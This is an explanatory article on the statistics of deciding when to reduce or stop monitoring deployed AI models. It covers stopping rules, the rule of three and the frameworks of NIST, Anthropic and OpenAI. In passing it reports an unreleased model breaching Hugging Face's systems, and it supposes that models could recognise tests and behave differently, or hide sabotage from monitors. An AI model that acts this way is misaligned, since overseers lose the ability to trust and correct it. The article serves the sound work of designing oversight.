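# When is it statistically safe to stop monitoring a deployed AI model?

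## What does it mean to stop monitoring a deployed model?

Companies that develop AI models keep checking them after release. They scan conversations for signs of harm, follow up on user complaints and repeat their safety tests on the deployed version. How long they should continue is an open question. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) raise it as "When should we stop re-evaluating models?" in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but do not answer it. The wording comes from Lukas Berglund's blog post "RE-Evaluating AI Models".

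They collected it, with many others, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (The centre seems to have changed its name since. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint guide from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The centre started with 23 papers, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants from the NIST AI Consortium. It also followed citations and suggestions until it had 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The result is a good guide to what practitioners found unsettled in mid-2025, but it shows little about how common each doubt was, because nobody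 counted how many participants shared it.

How often to check a deployed model, and what should prompt a check, are open questions. Participants asked whether the calendar or particular events should set the pace, and whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of March 2026, included the right cadence for monitoring in a short selection of the open questions. Berglund suggests that monitoring might stop when the developer withdraws the model or when more powerful models come into use. Either event makes the old model matter less, but neither gives any reason to think it safe. A developer with a long clean record, a run of monitored interactions in which no harmful behaviour turned up, wants to stop for a different reason, which is that it believes the evidence is now good enough.

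### Monitoring, re-evaluation and ways of doing less

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement after release, including prepared tests. A narrower definition is better for deciding when to stop. Here, monitoring means checking a model's behaviour in real use, through automated classifiers, reviewer models, human review or user reports. Re-evaluation means running prepared tests again on a deployed model.

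Monitoring draws on whatever users happen to ask, so it can support an estimate of the harm rate, the share of interactions in which a defined harmful behaviour occurs. A prepared test contains questions that the developer chose, often because they are difficult or dangerous, so a 2% failure rate on the test does not translate into a rate among ordinary users. The advantage of a prepared test is that its questions stay the same, so if the results are clearly worse in June than in January, a change in what users ask cannot be the cause. Both methods can miss harms. Monitoring finds only the harms that its classifiers and reviewers can recognise, in the uses that it reaches. Rao and colleagues raise the possibility that a model may recognise a prepared test as a test and behave differently.

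Evaluation and monitoring results also go out of date differently. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an essay from Oxford University's AI governance group AIGI, states that a conventional evaluation examines a fixed object and stays valid until the developer's next update. Re-evaluation can therefore follow the update schedule, at least for models that do not learn while in use. Monitoring has no such schedule, because the users can change overnight while the model stays the same.

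"Stopping" can then mean any of several things:

- The developer ends monitoring altogether. No new data arrive, and a later change comes to light only by accident.
- The developer samples fewer interactions. Reviewing one in a thousand where it used to review one in ten, it still sees every common kind of use, but it needs a hundred times as much traffic to collect the same number of checks.
- The developer runs its prepared tests less often. With a yearly test in place of a monthly one, a fault that appears the day after a test can last almost a year before the next.
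- The developer drops one test and keeps the rest. It goes blind to one kind of harm.
- The developer leaves some uses unwatched, for instance one group of business customers. From then on the record describes only the remaining uses.

There is pressure to do at least one of these. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about users' privacy and complained about the cost of thorough monitoring, especially for long AI agent tasks and wherever a person has to review the output. Some asked whether the level of risk should determine what to monitor, and when an AI feature inside a commercial product becomes too marginal to need monitoring. Those questions are about which uses to leave unmonitored, and the workshops did not settle them either.

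### What 300 clean interactions can show

Suppose a developer has set a tolerated rate of 1%, the highest harm rate it has said it will accept. (The rate would be far lower for a serious harm, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple.) The developer decides in advance to review 300 randomly chosen interactions and finds no harm in any of them.

A hypothesis test is a procedure for deciding whether data fit an assumption, called the null hypothesis, so badly that one should reject it. Here the null hypothesis is that the harm rate is 1% or more. If the rate were exactly 1%, each interaction would have a 99% chance of being harmless, and the chance of 300 harmless interactions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. The developer follows the usual convention of rejecting a null hypothesis that gives the data less than a 5% chance, so it concludes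 that the harm rate is below 1%.

The same calculation gives an upper confidence bound, which is the highest harm rate that the data do not rule out at the chosen level. For 300 clean interactions and a level of 95%, the bound is 0.99%, the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ equals 0.05. If one of the 300 interactions had been harmful, the bound would have been about 1.6%, and the developer could not have drawn its conclusion.

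The 95% means that the procedure wrongly passes at most about one in twenty of the models whose true harm rate is 1% or higher. It does not mean that this model has a 95% chance of being safe. The share of passing models that are bad also depends on how many models were bad to begin with, which can't be learned from the 300 interactions.

The multiplication is valid only if the interactions are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Suppose the developer had instead picked ten users and read thirty interactions from each, and that one user in a hundred is harmed in every interaction while the rest are never harmed. The 300 interactions then amount to ten observations. The chance that none of the ten users is affected is 0.99^10, or about 90%. A model that breaches the limit would therefore usually produce a clean record, so a clean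 record would be very weak evidence that the model is within the limit.

Using the result for any other period also requires a stable distribution. The distribution is the mix of requests that reach the model and how the model responds to them. It is stable if neither changes over time.

### The false all-clear and the false alarm

A developer can wrongly conclude that the harm rate is below the tolerated rate (a false all-clear) or that behaviour has become worse (a false alarm). The choice of null hypothesis determines which of these errors a test makes rare by design. How often the other error occurs depends on the amount of data.

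In a test meant to certify safety, the null hypothesis is that the model is not safe enough, as in the example. The guarantee then limits the probability of declaring the model safe when it isn't. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a guarantee of this form for testing before release. The method keeps a running upper bound on the probability that further use will produce failures of a kind not yet seen in testing. Testing may end once that bound is below a threshold set beforehand, and the theorem limits the probability of ending too early.

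Most methods for monitoring a deployed model take its safety as the null hypothesis and test for evidence against it. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the model's running risk never exceeds its nominal level by more than a set tolerance. Rejecting it raises an alarm, so the guarantee limits false alarms. The test's only other output is "continue testing", so the absence of an alarm never counts as permission to stop.

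In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) discuss models that make clinical predictions, not language models. They are right to object that, according to a review they cite, only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin since before release. The null hypothesis is that it has not, and they recommend the test as a way to demonstrate sustained performance. But failing to reject that hypothesis is weak evidence that it is true, because a test on a small sample can easily miss a real decline. Dolin and colleagues do note that a test can also limit missed deteriorations if it has enough power, meaning a high enough chance of detecting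 a drop of a given size. Ensuring that power requires a separate calculation and enough labelled data. To demonstrate sustained performance directly, one has to swap the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by more than the margin, and then reject it.

The two kinds of test can have very different thresholds on the same data. With the 300 interactions, the certifying test gives the all-clear only if it finds no harmful interaction, while a detecting test with a false-alarm rate below 5% raises the alarm only if it finds seven or more.

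| True harm rate | Chance that the certifying test gives the all-clear | Chance that the detecting test raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55% | under 0.1% |
| 1% (the tolerated rate) | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 39% |

A model with twice the tolerated harm rate gets past the detecting test without an alarm about six times in ten, but it almost never passes the certifying test. The drawback of the certifying test is that it also withholds its all-clear from a good model nearly half the time, as the top row shows. If the reviewers find between one and six harmful interactions, the detecting test raises no alarm and the certifying test gives no all-clear. In that range, a developer that treats the lack of an alarm as an all-clear is mistaken.

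A false all-clear is also harder to undo than a false alarm, because the developer stops monitoring and loses the data that would have revealed the mistake. After a false alarm, the developer investigates, gathers more data and will probably discover the error.

### The past rate and the future rate

A developer who stops monitoring relies on two claims. The past-rate claim is that the harm rate has been below the tolerated rate, and the future-rate claim is that it will stay there. Even a correct all-clear covers only the first.

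Data can support the past-rate claim directly. If the developer draws its 300 interactions at random from the complete log for June, every interaction has the same chance of selection, so the conclusion holds for June even if the mix of requests changed halfway through the month or harm was clustered among a few users. The developer still has to trust its reviewers to recognise harm, but it doesn't have to assume anything about how requests or harm varied during June.

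A sample from June is not enough to predict how a model will behave in July. Suppose two models have identical logs through the end of June, but one starts to behave badly on July 1. Any analysis of the June data gives the same result for both, so a forecast based on that result will be wrong for one of them. More data from June would make the estimate for June more precise but would not solve this problem. Extending the estimate to July requires assuming that the distribution is stable, or at least that there are limits on how far and how fast it can change.

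Dolin and colleagues do not make that assumption across time. They treat the data as independent and identically distributed within a period before release and within a period after it, but not across the two, because a possible difference between the periods is their reason for monitoring. A developer that stops monitoring because June was clean assumes that later data will follow the same distribution. The developer may be able to make part of this assumption true. It can promise to leave the model unchanged, which on Oxford AIGI's account of evaluations would keep the last test result valid. But it cannot promise that users will keep asking for the same things, and new users or new methods of misuse can raise the harm rate of an unchanged model. Statistical correction helps only with changes that somebody can describe. For example, the method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown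 Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* allows for a difference between the tasks in testing and those in deployment, but only if the difference is known.

One option is never to stop. NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Developers that do reduce monitoring rely on the future-rate claim to very different degrees, depending on what they cut. A developer that reviews one interaction in a thousand still collects evidence that can prove the claim wrong, only more slowly. If it stops monitoring one group of customers, it relies on the claim for that group alone. If it ends monitoring altogether, it relies on the claim for every use of the model for as long as the model stays in service.

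## How do AI developers decide how much to monitor and re-test?

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out when they will test their models and which protections they will keep in place. The frameworks mostly concern catastrophic harms, such as help with building a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing and frequency of testing among the features the frameworks share. Anthropic and OpenAI usually run a new assessment when a model is more capable, when the ways people can use it change, or at set intervals. Neither company has a rule that ends testing or monitoring after a long enough period without problems.

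### When a deployed model has to be tested again

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had a fairly precise rule for when to re-test. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the company made quick preliminary assessments of new and existing models, as needed, to see whether any was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a full assessment. A model met that description if its performance had improved as much as it would have with four times the training computation (a fourfold rise in "Effective Compute"), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do) had accumulated. If a model met neither condition, the policy was that "no further testing is necessary".

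The six-month condition matters most for a model already in use. Its parameters may stay the same while people find better prompts and build better software around it, so it can do more six months later. Anthropic used elapsed time as a proxy for these improvements because it could not measure them directly.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, no longer includes the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now commits to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. The report must document each model's evaluations and their results, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun them, so several reports could rely on the same tests of an unchanged model.

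Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose risks well beyond those of earlier models, either from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or from automating research. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically, which gives Anthropic more flexibility but means that outsiders can no longer work out when an analysis is due.

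According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was rewriting its main safety framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger levels in it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the existing framework to rate the company's new model, Astra, and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's training-safety practices as work in progress.

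OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has no timetable for re-testing a deployed model. It applies to a new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by existing safeguards. Examples are a new frontier model, a significant change in how an existing model is deployed (such as letting customers fine-tune it), and an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. If OpenAI has found that a model falls below its "High" danger level, smaller or modified versions of that model ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. OpenAI acknowledges that any single test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and it promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed" when methods for drawing out a model's capabilities improve.

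A calendar appears only in the company's legal paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how it meets European and Californian law. Every six months OpenAI will decide whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary on any of these grounds:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
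- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

The plan to release a more capable model resembles Berglund's suggestion that monitoring might stop once stronger models are in use, and it has the same weakness, because people may keep using the old model for a long time. The ground that capabilities are unchanged does not cover changes in how people use the model. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a separate commitment to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that new uses, new integrations or a serious incident have undermined its case for accepting the risk. It may also run lighter tests "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model.

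A rule that requires re-testing only after a jump in capability is partly circular, because a jump that nobody expected from an update will be found only if somebody tests for it anyway. The old Anthropic rule dealt with this fairly well, because its preliminary assessment could detect a jump and its six-month condition applied whether or not anyone had noticed one. OpenAI's main framework has no such safeguard. The six-monthly decision in its governance framework could serve as one, but only if OpenAI measures the model's capabilities before concluding that they have not changed.

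A more principled way to choose the interval is to test often enough to get a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, took this approach, aiming for new evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. For this to work, each test has to show a safety margin larger than any gain the model could make before the next test. A developer that knows the margin and the rate of improvement can calculate how long it is safe to wait.

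Anthropic's original policy had a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in scale. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques. It replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates in October 2024. Without a measurable margin, an interval of three or six months may be sensible, but it rests on judgement about how fast models improve and how much work the testers can do, rather than on a calculation.

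### How long monitoring has to continue

Monitoring real use raises a different problem, because there is no obvious event after which a developer should start again. Most of the rules set no end date. Under version 2.2, if a model needed the stronger protections that Anthropic called ASL-3, the company had to specify in advance what evidence would show the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. It also had to review the system's performance on "a reasonable cadence" and re-approve the protections at least once a year.

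A statistician would want the evidence fixed in advance, because that keeps a developer from deciding afterward that whatever it found was good enough. However, Anthropic gave no figure for the accepted range, and version 3.4 drops the requirement. Anthropic instead promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, including classifiers that screen conversations and continual work on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Anthropic does not say how much traffic a person or a slower, more careful classifier should examine.

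Anthropic can still reduce its monitoring. If it describes a protection in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes, and it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. If Anthropic reduced its monitoring the day after the cut-off date for a report's contents, the public might not hear of it for about seven months, because the cut-off can fall up to 30 days before publication and the next report can come six months after publication.

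*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, praises the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they largely rely on self-reporting. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions are right. A full outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the trustees who help oversee the company ask for one, or if the report covers models above a very high capability threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

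OpenAI treats monitoring as one of several safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company identifies a measure of effectiveness and a required threshold for each safeguard. For monitoring, the suggested measures include precision (the share of flagged interactions that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful interactions that the monitor flags). The framework doesn't set a minimum for either.

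Monitoring is nearly the only safeguard against some harms. OpenAI argues in its governance framework that post-deployment monitoring and similar measures may address harmful manipulation, such as covert influence campaigns, better than pre-release tests. That is reasonable, because a single persuasive message looks harmless and a campaign is visible only across many accounts. A developer that stops monitoring for manipulation therefore cannot rely on a good pre-release test result instead.

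European law is more specific about duration. Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Once the high-risk rules apply to a system, its provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, even if its record is clean. The provider may adjust the amount of monitoring to the risk. A general-purpose language model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful, so most of the models discussed here fall under a different part of the Act, which the code of practice explains in detail.

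The lighter treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models comes from the code. A developer qualifies for it by comparing its model with a reference model that has already gone through a risk assessment. This avoids much repeated work on near-identical models, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to every model that relies on it. Ten related models with satisfactory documentation may all depend on a single set of tests.

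California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and report critical safety incidents to the state. It sets no minimum period for monitoring. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that monitors less will tend to have less to report. OpenAI says it may learn of incidents through automated monitoring, its own staff, user feedback, regulators, the press and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Without automated monitoring, most of these sources would reveal an incident only after someone had noticed the harm.

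Registration with a regulator doesn't guarantee a monitoring plan either. Only 9% of the healthcare tools in the review that Dolin and colleagues cite had one, though some of the others may well be monitored without one.

### No sample size, error rate or stopping rule

A statistical rule for ending monitoring would need at least four numbers: the tolerated rate of harmful interactions, how many interactions to review, how many of those may be harmful, and the acceptable chance of a false all-clear. In the 300-interaction example, these were 1%, 300, zero and 5%. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's two frameworks contain none of these numbers and no other statistical stopping rule. Anthropic instead asks for "a strong argument" that risk is low, and OpenAI for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

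OpenAI includes a clean deployment record among the evidence that could support a claim that a model has good values. It describes this record as past deployments in which user reports, monitoring or manual inspection "show no significant evidence of unexpected value alignment failures". The framework doesn't specify how many interactions must be inspected, how good the monitor's recall must be or what makes evidence significant, so under this wording a clean record of 300 interactions qualifies as readily as one of three million.

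There are good reasons for leaving the numbers out. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. No company can estimate the rate of such events by waiting for them to happen. In version 2.2, Anthropic declined to set a pass mark for red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. It argued that the right mark would depend on other things, such as the quality of its monitoring and how quickly it could respond to a jailbreak. A weaker red-teaming result is tolerable if attackers will be caught quickly.

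Neither reason prevents a developer from stating what rate it tolerates for the more common events that monitoring does record, such as successful jailbreaks or breaches of the usage rules. It could also state the sample size behind its estimate of each rate. Companies may already have some of these figures internally. OpenAI's process calls for internal reports on how well its safeguards work, and OpenAI also documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A harm rate above a stated limit would be a natural condition to include.

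### What the companies have cut and what they never covered

The clearest documented reduction in monitoring or testing came in October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said that under the three-month cycle its teams had to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, and that its latest evaluations were better because it had finished them three days late.

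To judge that argument, suppose, for illustration, that a hurried test has a 50% chance of revealing a dangerous capability and a thorough one has an 80% chance. Two hurried tests in six months would together have a 75% chance if their failures were independent, so a single thorough test would be only slightly better. But a second hurried test often fails for the same reason as the first. Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Repeating a test with that omission adds little, so the combined chance for two hurried tests would be closer to 50%. However, the longer interval also means that a capability that appears just after a test can now go unexamined for six months instead of three.

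The change log of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists several cuts made in April 2025. OpenAI stopped measuring persuasion at each covered release, and instead handles it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a research list, saying that much of the relevant knowledge is secret and the materials are hard to obtain. It also prioritised continual red-teaming over safety drills. To explain these decisions and Anthropic's longer interval, the companies cited the quality of tests, the nature of the threat and the best use of staff. None of the decisions was based on a count of clean interactions.

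Developers may also have gaps in coverage, where they never monitored at all. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed such a gap in its own research, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments, including its coding agents, and on its most advanced training runs. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Even a clean record from the monitored runs would not show what happened in the others.

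OpenAI then extended its monitoring by running detectors on every token (each word or piece of a word) that a model produces. These detectors read the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement-learning training (training by reward) and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as one named Sol. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the highest danger level in cybersecurity, so it extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent.

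OpenAI's approach is one answer to a question from the NIST workshops about whether the level of risk should determine what to monitor. OpenAI based the decision on capability and increased monitoring as its models became more capable. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which gives any developer a motive to look for savings later. The company has not published a condition under which it would scale the monitoring back.

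Less public information is available about the monitoring of released models. The two companies' frameworks and change logs mention no case in which either company reduced its monitoring of a released model's real use, whether because of a clean record or for any other reason. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the frameworks do not state what share of conversations the companies review. A drop from one in ten to one in a thousand would not show up in them. Anthropic would have to disclose such a drop in a later Risk Report, but only if it considered the change noteworthy.

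## How much does a record without failures prove?

A record of three million interactions without harm is better evidence of safety than a record of 300. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after *n* independent clean interactions is about 3/*n*, which is about 1% for 300 interactions and one in a million for three million.

### The rule of three

The earlier bound for 300 clean interactions came from setting (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula for software that fails on each input with probability *p*, and it works for any number *n*:

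(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 300 interactions the rule gives 1%, and the exact bound is 0.99%. At 99% confidence the bound rises to 4.6/*n*, and one harmful interaction in the record raises the 95% bound to 4.7/*n*. These figures assume that the developer fixed *n* in advance rather than stopping when the results looked good.

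A million clean interactions give an upper bound of three harms per million interactions. At that rate, the next billion interactions would contain about 3,000 harms. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the record cannot rule out 3,000 harms. To lower the bound to one expected harm in the next billion, the developer would need three billion clean interactions.

Large developers do have traffic on that scale. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). But more traffic also means more opportunities for harm. If traffic is steady and the developer examines all of it, then after *T* days without a harm the bound is 3/*T* harms per day, whatever the volume. Thirty such days are compatible with one harm every ten days, whether a service handles a thousand interactions a day or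 a billion. Only the bound per interaction is lower for the larger service.

### The chance that the record stays clean

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the next *m* interactions will also be clean, which an upper bound does not. It needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible harm rates before any data arrive. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

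Averaged over that prior, the chance of *n* clean interactions is the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *m* clean interactions is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *m* more clean interactions after *n*:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After a million clean interactions, the next one is 99.9999% likely to be clean. The chance that the next million are all clean is 50%, and for the next billion it is about 0.1%. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same pattern for running time. If an observer with no prior knowledge has seen a program run for some period without failure, they should put the chance of it running that long again without failure at 50%.

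One can object that the uniform prior is absurd, because it puts 99% of the probability on harm rates above 1% and none on a model that never causes the harm. Suppose the developer instead gives a 1% chance to a perfect model and spreads the other 99% uniformly. A million clean interactions then multiply the odds that the model is perfect by about a million, from 99 to 1 against to roughly 10,000 to 1 in favour. The chance that the next billion interactions will all be clean is then about 99.99%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior.

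The prior matters a great deal, but this result also depends heavily on the harm rate assumed for an imperfect model. If that rate is uniformly distributed, an imperfect model would almost never get through a million interactions without causing harm, so a clean million looks like strong evidence of perfection. If an imperfect model instead causes harm once in a billion interactions, it would produce a clean million 99.9% of the time, and the record would hardly distinguish it from a perfect one. The probability of perfection would then stay at about 1%, and the chance of a clean next billion would be about 37%.

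The idea of a perfect program is natural for conventional software because, as Butler and Finelli note, a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Perfection is harder to defend for a language model, which normally picks its words partly at random. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small but non-zero probability of producing a harmful answer, even queries that the model refuses on most attempts. A failure rate of exactly zero is plausible mainly for harms that are beyond the model's abilities. For other harms, a developer should expect a small positive rate, and a million clean interactions are least informative in that case.

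### Limits on testing aircraft software and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They calculate that an observer without prior knowledge needs a billion failure-free hours of testing to have even odds that the next billion will also be failure-free. Prior knowledge helps only if it is already very strong. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must essentially believe it before the test begins.

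Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies in parallel until the first failure would take 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the rest take longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so only the record since the last change counts in full as evidence. Likewise, an AI developer that updates its model needs a reason to think the new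 version is no worse before it can carry over the old record.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how many miles of test driving it would take to show that autonomous vehicles are reliable. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Other comparisons need far more miles. Fortune (2016) reported the RAND Corporation's conclusion that testing could take hundreds of billions of miles and, in some cases, hundreds of years.

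Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, recalculated the 275 million miles with prior evidence included. An assessor need only state a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is already a hundred times safer than a human driver. Their method then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that belief, which assigns the remaining 10% probability to a death rate just above the limit. The requirement falls to 69 million miles, but with only 10% confidence in the same goal it rises to 476 million. Good evidence from design reviews or simulation can therefore cut the required driving by three-quarters, provided that the 90% confidence is well founded.

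Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that safety does not depend on the software being extremely reliable. They cite British guidance for nuclear power, which ruled out assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the system needed.

A popular AI model can accumulate a billion trials within days, which gives its developers one advantage over aircraft makers. However, those trials may not provide a billion trials' worth of evidence.

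### Missed, clustered and delayed harms

The rule of three assumes that every harmful interaction is visible, independent of the others and immediately recognisable. Each assumption can be relaxed with a short calculation.

Recall (the share of harms that the monitor flags) is the easiest to include. If the harm rate is *p* and recall is *r*, each interaction has a probability *pr* of producing a flagged harm. The clean record therefore bounds *pr* at 3/*n*, and the bound on the harm rate is

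*p* ≈ 3/(*nr*)

A monitor that catches half of all harms doubles the bound, and one that catches a tenth multiplies it by ten. Recall has to be measured in a test. If the monitor flags all 100 harmful examples in a test, the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound of about 97% on its recall, but only for harms like those examples. For a kind of harm that the monitor always misses, *r* is zero, and no number of clean interactions gives a bound.

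Correlation between interactions reduces the effective number of observations. If a developer reviews *k* interactions from each user, survey statisticians calculate the effective sample size by dividing the total number of interactions by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much more alike two interactions with the same user are than two with different users. In the earlier example of ten users with thirty interactions each, ρ is 1, so the 300 interactions count as ten, whereas they would count in full if ρ were 0. The formula is approximate for very rare harms, and ρ is difficult to estimate from a record that contains no harm. The cautious alternative is to count each user as a single observation.

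A record without failures proves less when people learn of harms only later, for instance when code written by a model fails or a patient's condition becomes clear. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval before the outcome is known the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud and can last months or years in clinical settings. If harms take 60 days to surface, a 150-day record with steady traffic contains only 90 days of usable evidence, so *n* shrinks by 40%. Indirect signals only partly make up for the missing outcomes. In Solozobov's experiments on about 590,000 card transactions, these signals always revealed a change in the mix of transactions but missed a change in which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions themselves looked the same as before.

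The corrections multiply if they are unrelated. The table applies them to a million clean interactions, 50 from each of 20,000 users. It assumes that recall is 80%, ρ is 0.1, and 60% of harms would have surfaced by now.

| Correction applied | Upper bound per million interactions | Harms compatible with the record in the next billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3,000 |
| Recall | 3.8 | 3,800 |
| Delay | 5 | 5,000 |
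| Correlation | 18 | 18,000 |
| All three | 37 | 37,000 |

Correlation weakens the bound the most here, although a ρ of 0.1 is fairly mild. Counting each user as one observation would give a bound of 150 per million before correcting for recall or delay.

### OpenAI's five months without a highest-severity case

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitor had examined tens of millions of trajectories over five months without finding a case in the highest severity category. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps an AI agent takes on a task, and these came from coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. The monitor, by then a version of GPT-5.4, read the agents' reasoning and actions as well as their final answers.

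For an illustrative 30 million trajectories, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one highest-severity case per ten million trajectories. Another five months at the same pace could then produce up to about three cases. If the monitor's recall for such cases were 50%, the figure would be six, and at 10% it would be thirty. OpenAI reported that the monitor had caught everything employees had flagged independently, and more. This is useful evidence about recall, but employees report only what they notice. An agent that deliberately hid sabotage would be harder for both the employees and the monitor to catch, and a flaw planted in code might surface only after the five months.

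Tens of millions of trajectories from one company's staff are also far from independent. The staff share code, tools and habits, and a few heavy users may account for many of the trajectories. The record probably combines several models, since OpenAI publicly deployed four GPT-5 series models between August 2025 and March 2026. Only the newest model's own part of the record is evidence of its safety, unless it is no more dangerous than the earlier models.

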